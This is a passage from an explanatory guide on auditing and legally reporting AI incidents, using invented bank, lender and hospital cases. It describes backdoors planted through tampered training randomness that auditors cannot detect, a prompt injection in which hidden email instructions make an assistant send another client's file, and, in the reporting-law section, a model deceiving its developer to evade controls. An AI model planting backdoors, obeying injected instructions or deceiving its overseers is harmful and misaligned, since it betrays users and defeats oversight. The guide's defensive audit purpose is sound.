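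Another result applies even when the auditor has the complete model and its training data, but only for certain simple kinds of network. The contractor tampers with the random numbers used in training, and the finished model looks like an honestly trained one. This result assumes that a certain mathematical problem is too hard to solve in a reasonable time. The tools described above do find many backdoors, and the result doesn't show that all backdoors in large networks are undetectable. But no auditor can certify a model as free of backdoors merely because the tests found none. Knowing who trained the model, on what data and with whose random numbers is better protection. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list how to provide assurance about that randomness as an open problem.

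Adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake, raise a similar difficulty. Many researchers have proposed detectors for them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed that a very good detector would imply a very good classifier.

Suppose that for every input altered by at most *r*, either the detector rejects it or the model classifies it correctly. If an attacker alters an input by at most *r*/2, a defender can search everything within *r*/2 of the altered input for one that the detector accepts, and use the model's classification of that one. The search will succeed because the original input is within range and the detector accepts it. Whatever the search finds is within *r* of the original, so the model must classify it correctly. The model, detector and search together therefore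 form a classifier that resists all changes up to *r*/2.

Researchers have found such classifiers very hard to build, so an auditor should be suspicious of a detector that seems to solve the problem. However, the search in the proof could take impossibly long, so a fast detector might exist even if no fast classifier does. The proof also concerns attackers who know about the detector and adapt to it, and a detector may still catch careless ones. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that researchers had tested only a small fraction of proposed detectors against attackers who adapt.

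Finally, a bizarre mistake doesn't show that anyone altered the input. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 unaltered photographs on which a standard image classifier of the time was right only about 2 per cent of the time. They chose the photographs because a similar classifier had got them wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how common such images are, but it shows that unaltered images can cause the same errors as an attack. If a hospital suspects that someone altered a scan, the auditor can compare the original file from the scanner with the file that reached the model.

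### A finding the auditor can defend

The auditor should therefore report a breach when records show unauthorised access, an unauthorised change or a loss of service to authorised users, and use the model's behaviour as supporting evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun similarly advise investigators to treat training-data tracing, comparisons of model weights and backdoor checks as indicators rather than automatic proof of what caused an incident.

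Records can also mislead. An edit logged under an authorised engineer's name may have been made by someone who stole the engineer's password, so the auditor should check the login details and ask what the engineer did that day. A log with no suspicious entries is good evidence against a breach only if it is complete and the suspect couldn't have edited it.

For the bank's labels, the possible combinations lead to different findings.

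| Records | Behaviour of the model | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The edit log shows changes by a clerk's account, which had no editing rights | The catch rate recovers after retraining on restored labels | A breach of integrity, which contributed to the performance failure |
| The same | Restoring the labels makes no measurable difference | A breach of integrity, with no established effect on performance |
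| Complete logs show only authorised edits, and the engineers confirm them | A tracing tool blames certain labels | A performance failure with a likely cause in the data; no breach established |
| The logs for the period are missing | A tracing tool blames certain labels | A performance failure; breach undetermined |

The last row will frustrate anyone convinced that the fraud ring was responsible, but the auditor can still report that the labels look suspicious, describe the test and give its error rates. The bank can then correct the labels and replace the shared password without proof of a breach.

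## Placing violations of law and ethics

The bank's auditor needs to make a separate finding on whether anyone broke the law or a stated ethical standard, because such a violation can occur with a performance failure, a security breach, both or neither.

| | No breach | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| No performance failure | A marketplace's search tool puts its owner's products first, as the owner asked, and competition law forbids this | A clerk copies customers' payment records and sells them, while the fraud model goes on meeting its targets |
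| Performance failure | A benefits program miscalculates the hours of home care that the rules entitle people to | The fraud ring relabels payments from one district, the model misses its target, and one ethnic group loses protection that the law guarantees |

The examples without a breach resemble real cases that CSET describes. Naver, Coupang and Amazon India have been accused of rigging their search and recommendation tools to favour their own products. In Arkansas, a program that set home care hours for people with disabilities mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. It got the hours wrong for more than 19 per cent of beneficiaries, and neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

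### Systems that work as designed

CSET calls the marketplace case *harm by design*, meaning the developer builds a system to do something harmful. *Integration harm* is a side effect of putting a working system into an unsuitable setting. Starbucks, for example, used software that matched staff shifts to predicted customer numbers. The software served the company's aim of saving money, but it gave workers constantly changing hours, often at short notice.

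Neither kind of harm is necessarily a violation. CSET counts some weapons as harm by design, although armies can use them lawfully. Changing workers' shifts at short notice may be legal in one city but illegal in another that requires advance notice. The auditor therefore has to name the rule and check that it applied at that place and time.

The two kinds of harm differ in intent, which outsiders often can't establish. In doubtful cases, CSET assumed the harm was unintentional. Only some laws require proof of intent, so an auditor should check whether the law in question does before spending weeks reading old emails.

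In CSET's random sample of 200 incidents, 89 involved an AI failure. But CSET's definition of failure includes biased output, even from a model that met its specification, so the count doesn't show how often violations happen without a performance failure.

### Setting violations apart because nobody attacked

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, keep ethical incidents out of their security scheme because those incidents have no attacker.

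The best argument for this is practical. The scheme records where a system's data, weights and code came from, so that responders can warn other organisations with the same vulnerability. The marketplace has no vulnerability to trace and nobody else to warn, and its owner just has to stop favouring its own products. The scheme is also the basis for a reporting standard at ETSI, a European standards body, and such a standard is easier to apply if it covers one kind of event.

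The presence of an attacker is a poor test of whether something is a violation. The clerk who sells customer records is an attacker, and the sale probably also breaks data protection law. Nor does the scheme keep violations separate from security incidents. It counts breaches of human rights and of certain laws among the harms that make an event a security incident. Its form also has a field for the regulations that the incident violated, so a security team that fills it in is making a legal judgement.

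The researchers may not be the right people to judge whether an incident violated law or ethics. When three of them independently tagged the same five incidents, their answers overlapped by an average of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. They disagreed most about how to classify harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. It is reasonable to leave a violation out of the security file if nothing was breached, but then someone else has to record it.

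### Counting a violation as a harm

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* treats a violation as one of the harms an incident can cause. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. It lists the same four harms that Bieringer and colleagues list for security incidents: damage to health; disrupted critical infrastructure; harm to property, communities or the environment; and breaches of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard.

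The word "use" lets the definition cover systems that work perfectly. An auditor can record the cause in one field and the violation in another, without deciding whether discrimination is a security problem or a performance problem. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that some classification schemes sort incidents by cause and others by harm, and that a database can use several at once because they describe different aspects of an incident.

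The list of harms doesn't mention competition law, though, so the marketplace would qualify only if its rivals' lost sales count as harm to property or communities. A company that illegally deletes its logs breaks the law without causing an AI incident if the deletion harms nobody.

Legislators define incidents differently. Sidhu and colleagues compare the EU's AI Act with California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models. Under the EU Act, infringing EU obligations that protect fundamental rights can be a "serious incident". California's "critical safety incident" covers events such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, but has no category for discrimination. The EU wording also requires "an incident or malfunctioning" of the system, and the Act doesn't define "incident" on its own, so it is unclear whether a discriminatory model that works as designed would qualify.

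A database entry also doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. The OECD's monitor uses language models to classify news stories, and the OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Until it does, an entry under "violations of human rights" means only that journalists reported something of that kind.

### Giving ethics its own audit

In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) describe a structured process for assessing whether the past or present behaviour of a person, department or technical system is consistent with relevant principles or norms. They call it "post-compliance" because it concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond obeying the law. For instance, a lender might lawfully buy data on people's shopping habits and still break a published promise to use only financial records.

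The case for a separate audit is that ethical questions often have no single right answer for a statistician or security specialist to find. Using personal data, for example, can improve a public service but reduce privacy. Mökander and colleagues want auditors to make such trade-offs visible, consult the people affected and get the organisation to defend its choice publicly.

They call the main weakness "ethics shopping", meaning that organisations can pick whichever principles justify what they already do. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) adds that these audits usually lack specific benchmarks, and that general principles give auditors little guidance on what to look for in a system.

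Actual audits also seem to fall short of the ideal. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed 34 people in the field across seven countries for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*. The audits focused on bias, privacy and explainability. They tended to lack robust involvement of affected people, measures of success and reporting to outsiders.

The word "post-compliance" can mislead an incident investigator. If the bank's security and performance examiners assume that the ethics audit covers discrimination law, and the ethics auditors assume that somebody has already checked compliance with that law, nobody will check it. The bank needs a lawyer on the team whether or not it commissions an ethics audit.

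### Writing the law into the specification

Another option is to make legal and ethical duties part of the specification, so that a violation becomes a performance failure. Mökander and colleagues give a good argument for this, drawing on earlier safety research. Most serious errors in automated decisions come from flawed requirements rather than faulty code, though people look for a broken part to fix after something goes wrong. If the marketplace's specification had said that the seller's identity must not affect a product's rank, a tester could have swapped the sellers' names and checked whether the ranking changed.

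This works well for some duties, but only partly for others.

| Duty | What a test can check | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs for six months | The date of the oldest log | Very little |
| Give each person the hours of care the rules allow | The program's answers on sample cases | Cases where the rules are ambiguous |
| Use personal data only for the purpose people were told about | The purpose logged with each query | Whether that was the real purpose |
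| Get consent before using someone's data | Whether the person ticked the box | Whether they understood it and could have refused |
| Do not disadvantage a group without justification | The size of the disadvantage | Whether the justification is good enough |

The last three rows depend on purpose, consent and justification. An analyst could run the same query on customers' locations to catch fraud or to target advertisements, and the system would behave the same way. The auditor would need to interview the analyst or see where the results went.

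An owner could also leave an inconvenient legal duty out of the specification. The law would still apply, so the audit would find a violation but no performance failure. Rewriting the specification afterwards and judging the earlier model against it would be wrong, because the engineers built what the owner asked for. The fault lies with whoever wrote or approved the requirements.

The most workable arrangement combines this option with the OECD's. The auditor records every violation as a harm, names the rule broken, and notes any failure or breach that contributed. The owner then adds any duties that a test can check to the specification, so that routine monitoring catches later violations. Questions of purpose, consent and justification go to a lawyer or an ethics reviewer, who will need the other examiners' evidence.

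### Equal error rates and an unequal result

Lending shows why measurement may not settle whether a violation occurred. Suppose 1,600 people from group A and 1,600 from group B apply to a lender for loans. All the figures are invented, including those for who would have repaid. A real lender never learns that about the people it refuses.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 1,000 | 700 |
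| Of these, approved | 900 | 630 |
| Applicants who would default | 600 | 900 |
| Of these, approved | 60 | 90 |
| All approvals | 960 (60%) | 720 (45%) |
| Correct decisions | 1,440 (90%) | 1,440 (90%) |

The model meets the specification, which requires 90 per cent accuracy in each group, and nobody has tampered with the model or its data. The error rates are equal, because in both groups the model approves 90 per cent of the people who would repay and 10 per cent of those who would default. Yet group A's approval rate is 15 percentage points higher than the other group's.

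The gap follows from the arithmetic. With these error rates,

approval rate = 0.1 + 0.8 × (share of applicants who would repay)

That share is 62.5 per cent in group A and 43.75 per cent in group B. To approve both groups equally, the lender would have to accept unequal error rates, or use a model that can't distinguish good borrowers from bad ones. This is one of the conflicts between definitions of fairness that Mökander and colleagues say an audit can't resolve.

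The model never sees which group an applicant belongs to. It does see income and postcode, and both differ between the groups. Suppose that if group B's applicants had group A's incomes but kept their own postcodes, their approval rate would rise from 45 to 54 per cent. If they also had group A's postcodes, it would rise to 60. So 9 points of the gap run through income and 6 through postcode. (The example assumes that the order of the changes makes no difference. In practice it can, as it did for the invented hospital.)

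A court may treat these paths differently. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it has a discriminatory effect and no legitimate business justification. The lender can argue that income affects whether people can repay. Postcode is harder to defend. It might help estimate the value of a house that secures a mortgage, but for a small unsecured loan the lender would have to show what it adds. The 9 points could therefore be lawful and the 6 unlawful.

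Error rates can't show this, because they depend only on the decisions and the outcomes. Another lender, with different applicants, could ignore postcode and still produce exactly the same table. Its approval rates and error rates would all match the first lender's, but none of its gap would come from using postcode.

The split also depends on assumptions about what causes what. Living far from well-paid jobs may lower someone's income, in which case where people live causes part of the 9 points. Group B's incomes may be lower because employers discriminated against its members. A lender could legally rely on those incomes and still break its own promise not to deepen existing inequality.

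The lender might also have chosen postcodes to keep group B out. That would raise a claim of intentional discrimination, and the evidence would be in design documents and messages. The auditor also needs to know who belongs to which group, and many lenders don't hold that information. Without it, as Mökander and colleagues point out, an auditor can't determine whether there is a disparate impact.

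### A legal answer that depends on the date

If this lender operates in the United States, the answer may have changed in July 2026 even if the model did not. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the regulation's "effects test", its version of disparate impact, to 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, has removed the test. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the new rule took effect on 21 July and states that the Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability.

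So the regulator could view those 6 points differently on 20 July and 21 July. Whether the law itself changed is disputed. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* presents the amendments as clarifying what the statute already required. On that reading, the gap did not violate the Act on either date. If the rule's opponents are right, the gap still violates the Act. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading.

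The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community organisations sued over the rollback of fair lending protections on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

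An auditor can't settle whether disparate-impact liability applies, but can write a finding that holds either way. The auditor might write that 6 points of the gap arise through the use of postcode, that the lender has offered no evidence to justify using it, and that this is a violation if disparate-impact liability applies. State law may impose separate duties. If the lender has publicly promised to avoid unjustified gaps, the auditor can find an ethical violation whatever the courts decide about the Act.

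### Declaring the causal paths in advance

Once the lender learns from the audit that 6 points run through postcode, it could change its story and claim a business reason for using postcodes. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose that firms publish a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what, before they deploy a model. The firm labels each path from the protected characteristic to the decision as permitted or forbidden. Each decision then gets a signed record containing a hash of the graph, so the firm can't replace the graph later without detection.

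The auditor calculates a *causal harm rate*, the share of applicants whose decision would flip if their group changed and the change could affect the decision only through the forbidden paths. Suppose the lender labels postcode as forbidden, and the postcode path would flip 6 per cent of decisions, all to group B's disadvantage. The rate would be 0.06, slightly above the limit of 0.05 that Kareem and Çeliktaş use. The rate can also reveal harm that partly cancels out in a gap. If postcode turned 10 per cent of decisions against group B and 4 per cent in its favour, the gap would still be 6 points, but the rate would be 0.14.

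Kareem and Çeliktaş tested the idea on 10,000 synthetic credit applicants, matched in overall make-up to figures from the Palestine Monetary Authority. When gender affected approval only through debt and credit scores, paths they had labelled as permitted, the model approved 32.1 per cent of men and 25.5 per cent of women, and the causal harm rate was zero. When they added direct discrimination, the model approved 45.0 per cent of men and 16.3 per cent of women, and the causal harm rate rose to 0.430. Ordinary measures of approval gaps and error rates rose too, but they had also shown a disparity in the permitted case and couldn't identify which path it came from.

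A third test is less convincing. It penalised applicants over 55, with age meant as a proxy for gender, and produced a rate of 0.386. But the published equations generate age without reference to gender, so it is hard to see how age could serve as a proxy.

The method's greatest weakness is its reliance on the graph. When Kareem and Çeliktaş deleted the arrow for direct discrimination and changed nothing else, the rate fell from 0.430 to 0.012, low enough for the discriminatory model to pass. Adding a false arrow made little difference. A firm that wants to pass therefore has an incentive to leave arrows out. Experts may also disagree in good faith about what belongs in the graph. The two experts who drew the study's arrows and labels agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 on the arrows and 0.74 on which arrows to permit.

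The firm also chooses its own labels. If the lender declares postcode a permitted path, its causal harm rate drops to zero, but its applicants are no better off. The signatures don't help, because they show that nobody altered a record after signing it, not that the record was true. Kareem and Çeliktaş assume that the firm issuing the records is honest.

It is still useful for the lender to commit to its labels in advance. A regulator could read them before anyone applied for a loan and ask why postcode was permitted. After an incident, the auditor could hold the lender to its earlier answer. But a court would decide which paths are acceptable under the law, so the auditor should calculate the rate twice, once with the lender's labels and once with the disputed paths marked as forbidden.

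### Tricking a model and computer misuse law

Sometimes the person who fooled the system may have broken the law. Computer misuse laws mostly date from before machine learning, and many of their offences require *unauthorised access*. An attack in the auditor's sense includes any attempt at unauthorised use, so it may not meet that requirement.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to search. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he had not entered any part of the system that was off limits to him. On that reasoning, a customer who gets a chatbot to give a forbidden answer through their own account has probably not gained unauthorised access.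 The argument for unauthorised access is stronger if hidden instructions in an email make the advisory firm's assistant send the attacker another client's file, which the attacker had no right to open.

The Court left open whether written policies can put something off limits, or whether only technical barriers can. This question matters for language models because their safety rules are often just text that the model is supposed to follow. A lawyer could argue that such a rule is a barrier like a password, or that it is merely a policy.

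Some computer offences don't require unauthorised access. The US Act also covers intentionally causing damage without authorisation by sending code, commands or information to a computer, and damage includes impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a separate offence for unauthorised acts that impair a computer's operation or the reliability of its data. Poisoned labels, or a flood of computationally demanding requests, could fall under either law even if the sender never saw a private record.

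Laws against unauthorized computer access are a poor fit for a sticker that makes a car misread a stop sign, since whoever placed it never connected to the car's computer. That person may well have committed another crime, such as endangering road users. In any such case, the auditor should record what the person accessed or changed, which technical controls were meant to prevent it, and what the written rules allowed, because a prosecutor will need this information to choose the charge.

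## Recording and reporting the finding

By the end of July, the bank's auditor has reached several conclusions, some much better supported than others. The edit log proves that a clerk's account changed labels it wasn't authorized to change, but not who was using it. If the auditor writes only that "an attack degraded the model", readers can't tell what the records prove from what the auditor inferred, and the bank might fire an innocent clerk.

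### What goes into a written finding

A usable finding has separate entries for the event, its class, the property lost, the causal factors and any violation. Each entry needs its own evidence and statement of confidence. The example below uses invented results to show what the bank's finding might look like.

| Entry | Finding | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | In June the model caught 58 per cent of fraud by value | Labels that staff confirmed by phoning customers | High |
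| Class | A performance failure and a breach | The specification requires 75 per cent, and the access policy gives clerks no editing rights | High |
| Property lost | Integrity of the label table | The edit log, which agrees with the nightly hashes | High |
| Causal factor | False labels lowered the catch rate | Ten models trained on restored labels all beat ten trained on the June labels | High |
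| Causal factor | Instant transfers lowered it too | The May model also does worse on June payments | Medium, because staff confirmed few labels for transfers |
| Person responsible | Not established | A shared password, and no record of the device | No finding |
| Violation | One ethnic group may have lost protection that the law guarantees | Losses by district, as a stand-in for ethnic group | Low |

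The auditor should define the confidence ratings, for example by using "high" for at least 95 per cent sure, "medium" for 70 to 95 and "low" for anything less. The percentages are judgements, but without them one reader may take "medium" to mean an even chance and another near certainty. A single rating for the whole report would hide how errors accumulate. If the auditor is 95 per cent sure of each of four independent claims, there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one is wrong.

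Confidence in a finding also depends on what the auditor could access. A report of "no sign of tampering" is strong evidence if the auditor read complete edit logs, but very weak evidence if they could only send test prompts. The auditor therefore has to write down what they examined, what they couldn't reach and which records were missing.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out wording rules for a public collection that doesn't itself rule on every factual claim. Editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" about a claim in a pending lawsuit, and continue to do so after a settlement without an admission. If a company admits an event, editors can state the event plainly but stay cautious about disputed causes or harm. Once a court or regulator has formally found a violation, editors state that directly. By the same standard, the bank's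 auditor can state plainly that the clerk's account changed the labels, but would need to hedge any claim that the clerk made the changes.

Findings change as new evidence arrives. If the bank later recovers network records that identify the device, the auditor should add a dated amendment to the finding and keep the earlier version, because people may already have acted on it.

### Separate records for vulnerabilities and incidents

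If the bank wants to warn others, it needs a form that other organisations can read. Bieringer and colleagues built one for AI security incidents. They began in 2024 by calling twelve specialists in areas such as security testing and market oversight and asking each what they wanted from it.

The form has two kinds of record. A vulnerability record describes a system and its weakness: the model's type and version, its intended use, the origin of its data, weights and code, the method of attack, and whether the attack targeted only the model. An incident record describes one event: who had access to each component, which security measures were in place and whether someone bypassed them, what harm followed, and whether the same thing could happen to other systems.

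Each vulnerability record can link to several incidents, and each incident record to several vulnerabilities. At the bank, the shared password would be one vulnerability, and a retraining script that accepts labels without checking them would be another. The June relabelling depended on both. If someone had also used the password in March to copy customer records, that incident would link only to the password. The security team could then find both incidents when it replaced the password. Another bank with the same script could learn of the script's weakness without reading about the first bank's customers.

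The form suits breaches better than performance failures. Instant transfers helped cause the June failure, but they are not a weakness that the fraud ring exploited, so the auditor could mention them only in the comments. The form also has no field for confidence.

Early reviewers found the form bureaucratic, because it asks for details that a reporter may not know or a company may not want to share. Bieringer and colleagues reply that organisations can use part of it. Which fields should be mandatory is still an open question, so two organisations could fill in different fields and produce records that are hard to compare.

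The form doesn't yet cover AI agents. For these, Pustozerova and colleagues propose recording both the autonomy the designers intended and the autonomy the agent had during the incident. For example, an assistant's designers may have required a person to approve every payment, but a user may have switched approval off.

Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that an attacker could provoke an incident at a company that has to report it, in order to get confidential details disclosed. They distinguish the evidence an organisation keeps from the part it discloses, and suggest that standard reports use broad categories and avoid free text. The bank could keep its full finding and share only the coded fields, but outsiders would then not see the reasoning behind each rating.

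ETSI selected the form in late 2025 as the basis for its standard. Bieringer and colleagues describe the standard as established in one passage and as awaiting acceptance in another, so an organisation should check its status before claiming to follow it.

### How closely coders agree

A shared form is useful only if different people fill it in alike. In their test with three coders and five incidents, the researchers measured agreement with the *Jaccard index*. For two people with sets of tags *A* and *B*, this is the number of tags that both used, divided by the number that at least one of them used:

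J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The index ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Two coders who each assign ten tags and share eight have used twelve different tags between them, so their index is 8/12, or 0.67. The five incidents scored from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71. Two coders with ten tags each would have to share a little over eight to reach that mean.

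This is encouraging for a form with so many open-ended questions, but five incidents are too few to show much. If coders disagreed badly about a quarter of all incidents, a random sample of five would still contain none of those about 24 per cent of the time (0.75<sup>5</sup>). The coders had also helped to develop the form, and two of the researchers had already tried it on 16 incidents and reworded some questions. A hospital security officer new to the form would probably agree with a colleague less often.

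The mean also combines easy questions with hard ones. Two people reading the same article will usually record the same date and model name. The coders disagreed most about harm, on which many legal duties depend. They also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other systems, and there is no standard method for assessing this. The bank could ask a fraud analyst and a lawyer to fill in the harm fields separately, then record any disagreement in the file.

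Bieringer and colleagues also had ChatGPT fill in the form for incidents from the AI Incident Database. Its agreement with people was only about 0.55, or roughly seven shared tags in ten. They conclude that language models should only support human coders, and they prefer to automate the work by copying details from model cards. Newer models may do better, but a good average could still hide errors in the fields about harm, so a person should check those fields first.

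### Uncertain cases in public databases

Editors of public databases have more experience of classifying incidents on limited evidence. Bieringer and colleagues report that by July 2026 the OECD's monitor held more than 16,600 entries and the AI Incident Database more than 1,500. They note that most such databases rely on media articles rather than reports from the organisations involved.

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed an earlier set of more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable. Mandatory reporting would not remove it, because even a system's owner may have lost the logs or never recorded what a user changed. It may also be impossible to know whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues recommend recording the uncertainty, for instance with the "known"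 and "potential" labels that Pittaras and McGregor use for causes.

Repeated revisions to the definitions and examples for CSET's harm categories reduced disagreement between annotators but didn't eliminate it. Paeth and colleagues attributed some of the remaining disagreement to the annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. Intangible harm is especially difficult to classify because an annotator often can't tell whether it occurred or merely could have. For example, if a stranger receives a patient's test results, the hospital may never learn whether the stranger read them.

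Even the date can be uncertain. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm's problematic parts came into use or when the harm ended. The bank has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the catch rate fell in June but the first false label may date from May. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the harmful event if they can, otherwise the date harm first occurred, and a publication date only as a last resort. Editors can add a short note to explain a choice that isn't obvious.

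The database's editors also treat misuse, failure and security as overlapping categories, so an incident can fall under more than one. Their security category assumes an attacker, which puts an accidental leak under failure. An auditor searching the database for breaches of confidentiality should therefore check both security and failure. The editors normally leave out routine outages and attack demonstrations that harmed nobody, so a weakness with no entry isn't necessarily rare.

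### Legal duties to report

Public databases exist mainly to help people learn from incidents, while regulators may also want to hold somebody responsible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine safety-critical industries in the United States and observes that reporting systems rarely pursue both aims. People are less willing to volunteer information to an agency that can fine them. An organisation that wants candid accounts from its engineers should therefore collect them separately from its legal notices, although a court may still be able to demand those accounts.

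The table compares the main legal categories as of December 2026. Two of its rows describe duties that don't yet apply.

| Law or code | Trigger | Attacker needed? | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for providers of high-risk systems | A *serious incident*: death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or infringement of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | No | A national market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
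| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, for signatories whose models pose systemic risk | A *serious incident* involving the model, including a serious cybersecurity breach | No | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | First report in 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | A *personal data breach*, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | No; accidents count | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | 72 hours where feasible; the people affected without undue delay |
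| NIS2, the EU directive on the security of essential and important services | A *significant incident* that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | No, but the first warning must state whether the organisation suspects malice | The national incident response team or another competent authority | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month after that |
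| California's SB 53, for frontier developers | A *critical safety incident*, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, for large frontier developers | The same definition as California's | No | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |
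| Illinois's SB 315, for large frontier developers | The calendar, not an event | No | No incident notice under this duty; an independent auditor examines the developer | Every year, from 2028 |

Sidhu and colleagues set out the AI Act's deadlines. They also report that New York adopted California's definition in place of an earlier one with much higher thresholds, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives New York's deadline and start date. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits.

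None of these duties depends on finding an attacker, so an organisation that rules out a security issue because nobody attacked it could miss a 24-hour deadline. A serious attack also doesn't always have to be reported. Under California's definition, theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, unless the event qualifies in another way. A model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls can qualify before anyone is hurt, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

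The code's reporting duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the official form to 4 November 2025. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make providers somewhat less reluctant to report early.

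The GDPR entry may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. An organisation should check that the proposal has become law before relying on the longer deadline.

Some sectors have their own reporting rules. EU banks report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that a financial firm would also report under Article 73 of the AI Act only if the incident involved fundamental rights, as with discriminatory loan approvals. The bank's fraud model falls outside Article 73 because of the AI Act's exemption for fraud detection.

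### Whether Article 73 applies yet

Article 73's start date is less clear than the table suggests. Pustozerova and colleagues give it as 2 August 2026, because the EU's July amendment postponed only certain parts of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the postponed parts include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Those rules start at the same time as the logging duties, in December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for Annex I products.

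Even then, the amended Article 111 will exempt most systems already in use (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, Future of Life Institute's copy of the official EU text). According to the amendment's recitals, one unit on the market in time exempts later units of the same type, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

On the most natural reading, Article 73 formally applies, but no provider yet has a duty to report under it. A lawyer could argue otherwise, and a cautious provider might report a death anyway. Providers can prepare with the draft guidance and form in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

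Who receives the report depends on who built the system. A company that develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it will usually report to the AI Office. Exceptions include AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, for which the company reports to a national authority.

### One hospital event under several names

In this invented example, a large hospital in an EU country runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions about appointments and test results. A supplier built it on another company's general-purpose model. On the evening of 9 November 2026 the supplier installs an update with a mistake in the filter that limits each search to the patient's own records. Overnight the chatbot shows parts of 240 patients' records to other patients. A nurse reports the leak, and the hospital confirms it at 08:00 on 10 November.

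The hospital's auditor can record a performance failure, because the specification allows the chatbot to show patients only their own records. The disclosure is also a breach of confidentiality. The causal factors are the faulty filter and the lack of a test in which one patient asks for another's results. The auditor leaves the violation entry open, because a personal data breach doesn't by itself prove that the hospital's security was inadequate under the GDPR.

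| Legal name | Does the event qualify? | Who would report | Latest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data breach (GDPR) | Yes | The hospital, to the authority and probably to the patients | 08:00 on 13 November for the authority |
| Significant incident (NIS2) | Probably, given the distress that leaked health records can cause | The hospital | 08:00 on 11 November for the warning and 08:00 on 13 November for the notification |
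| Serious incident (AI Act, Article 73) | Probably not yet, and later only if the chatbot is high-risk | The supplier | 25 November, if the duty applied |
| Serious incident (general-purpose AI code) | Probably not, because the fault was in the supplier's filter and not in the model | The model's developer | None |
| Critical safety incident (California, and New York from 2027) | No; nothing in the event meets the definition | The model's developer | None |
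| Annual audit (Illinois) | Not applicable; no event triggers it | Nobody | None |

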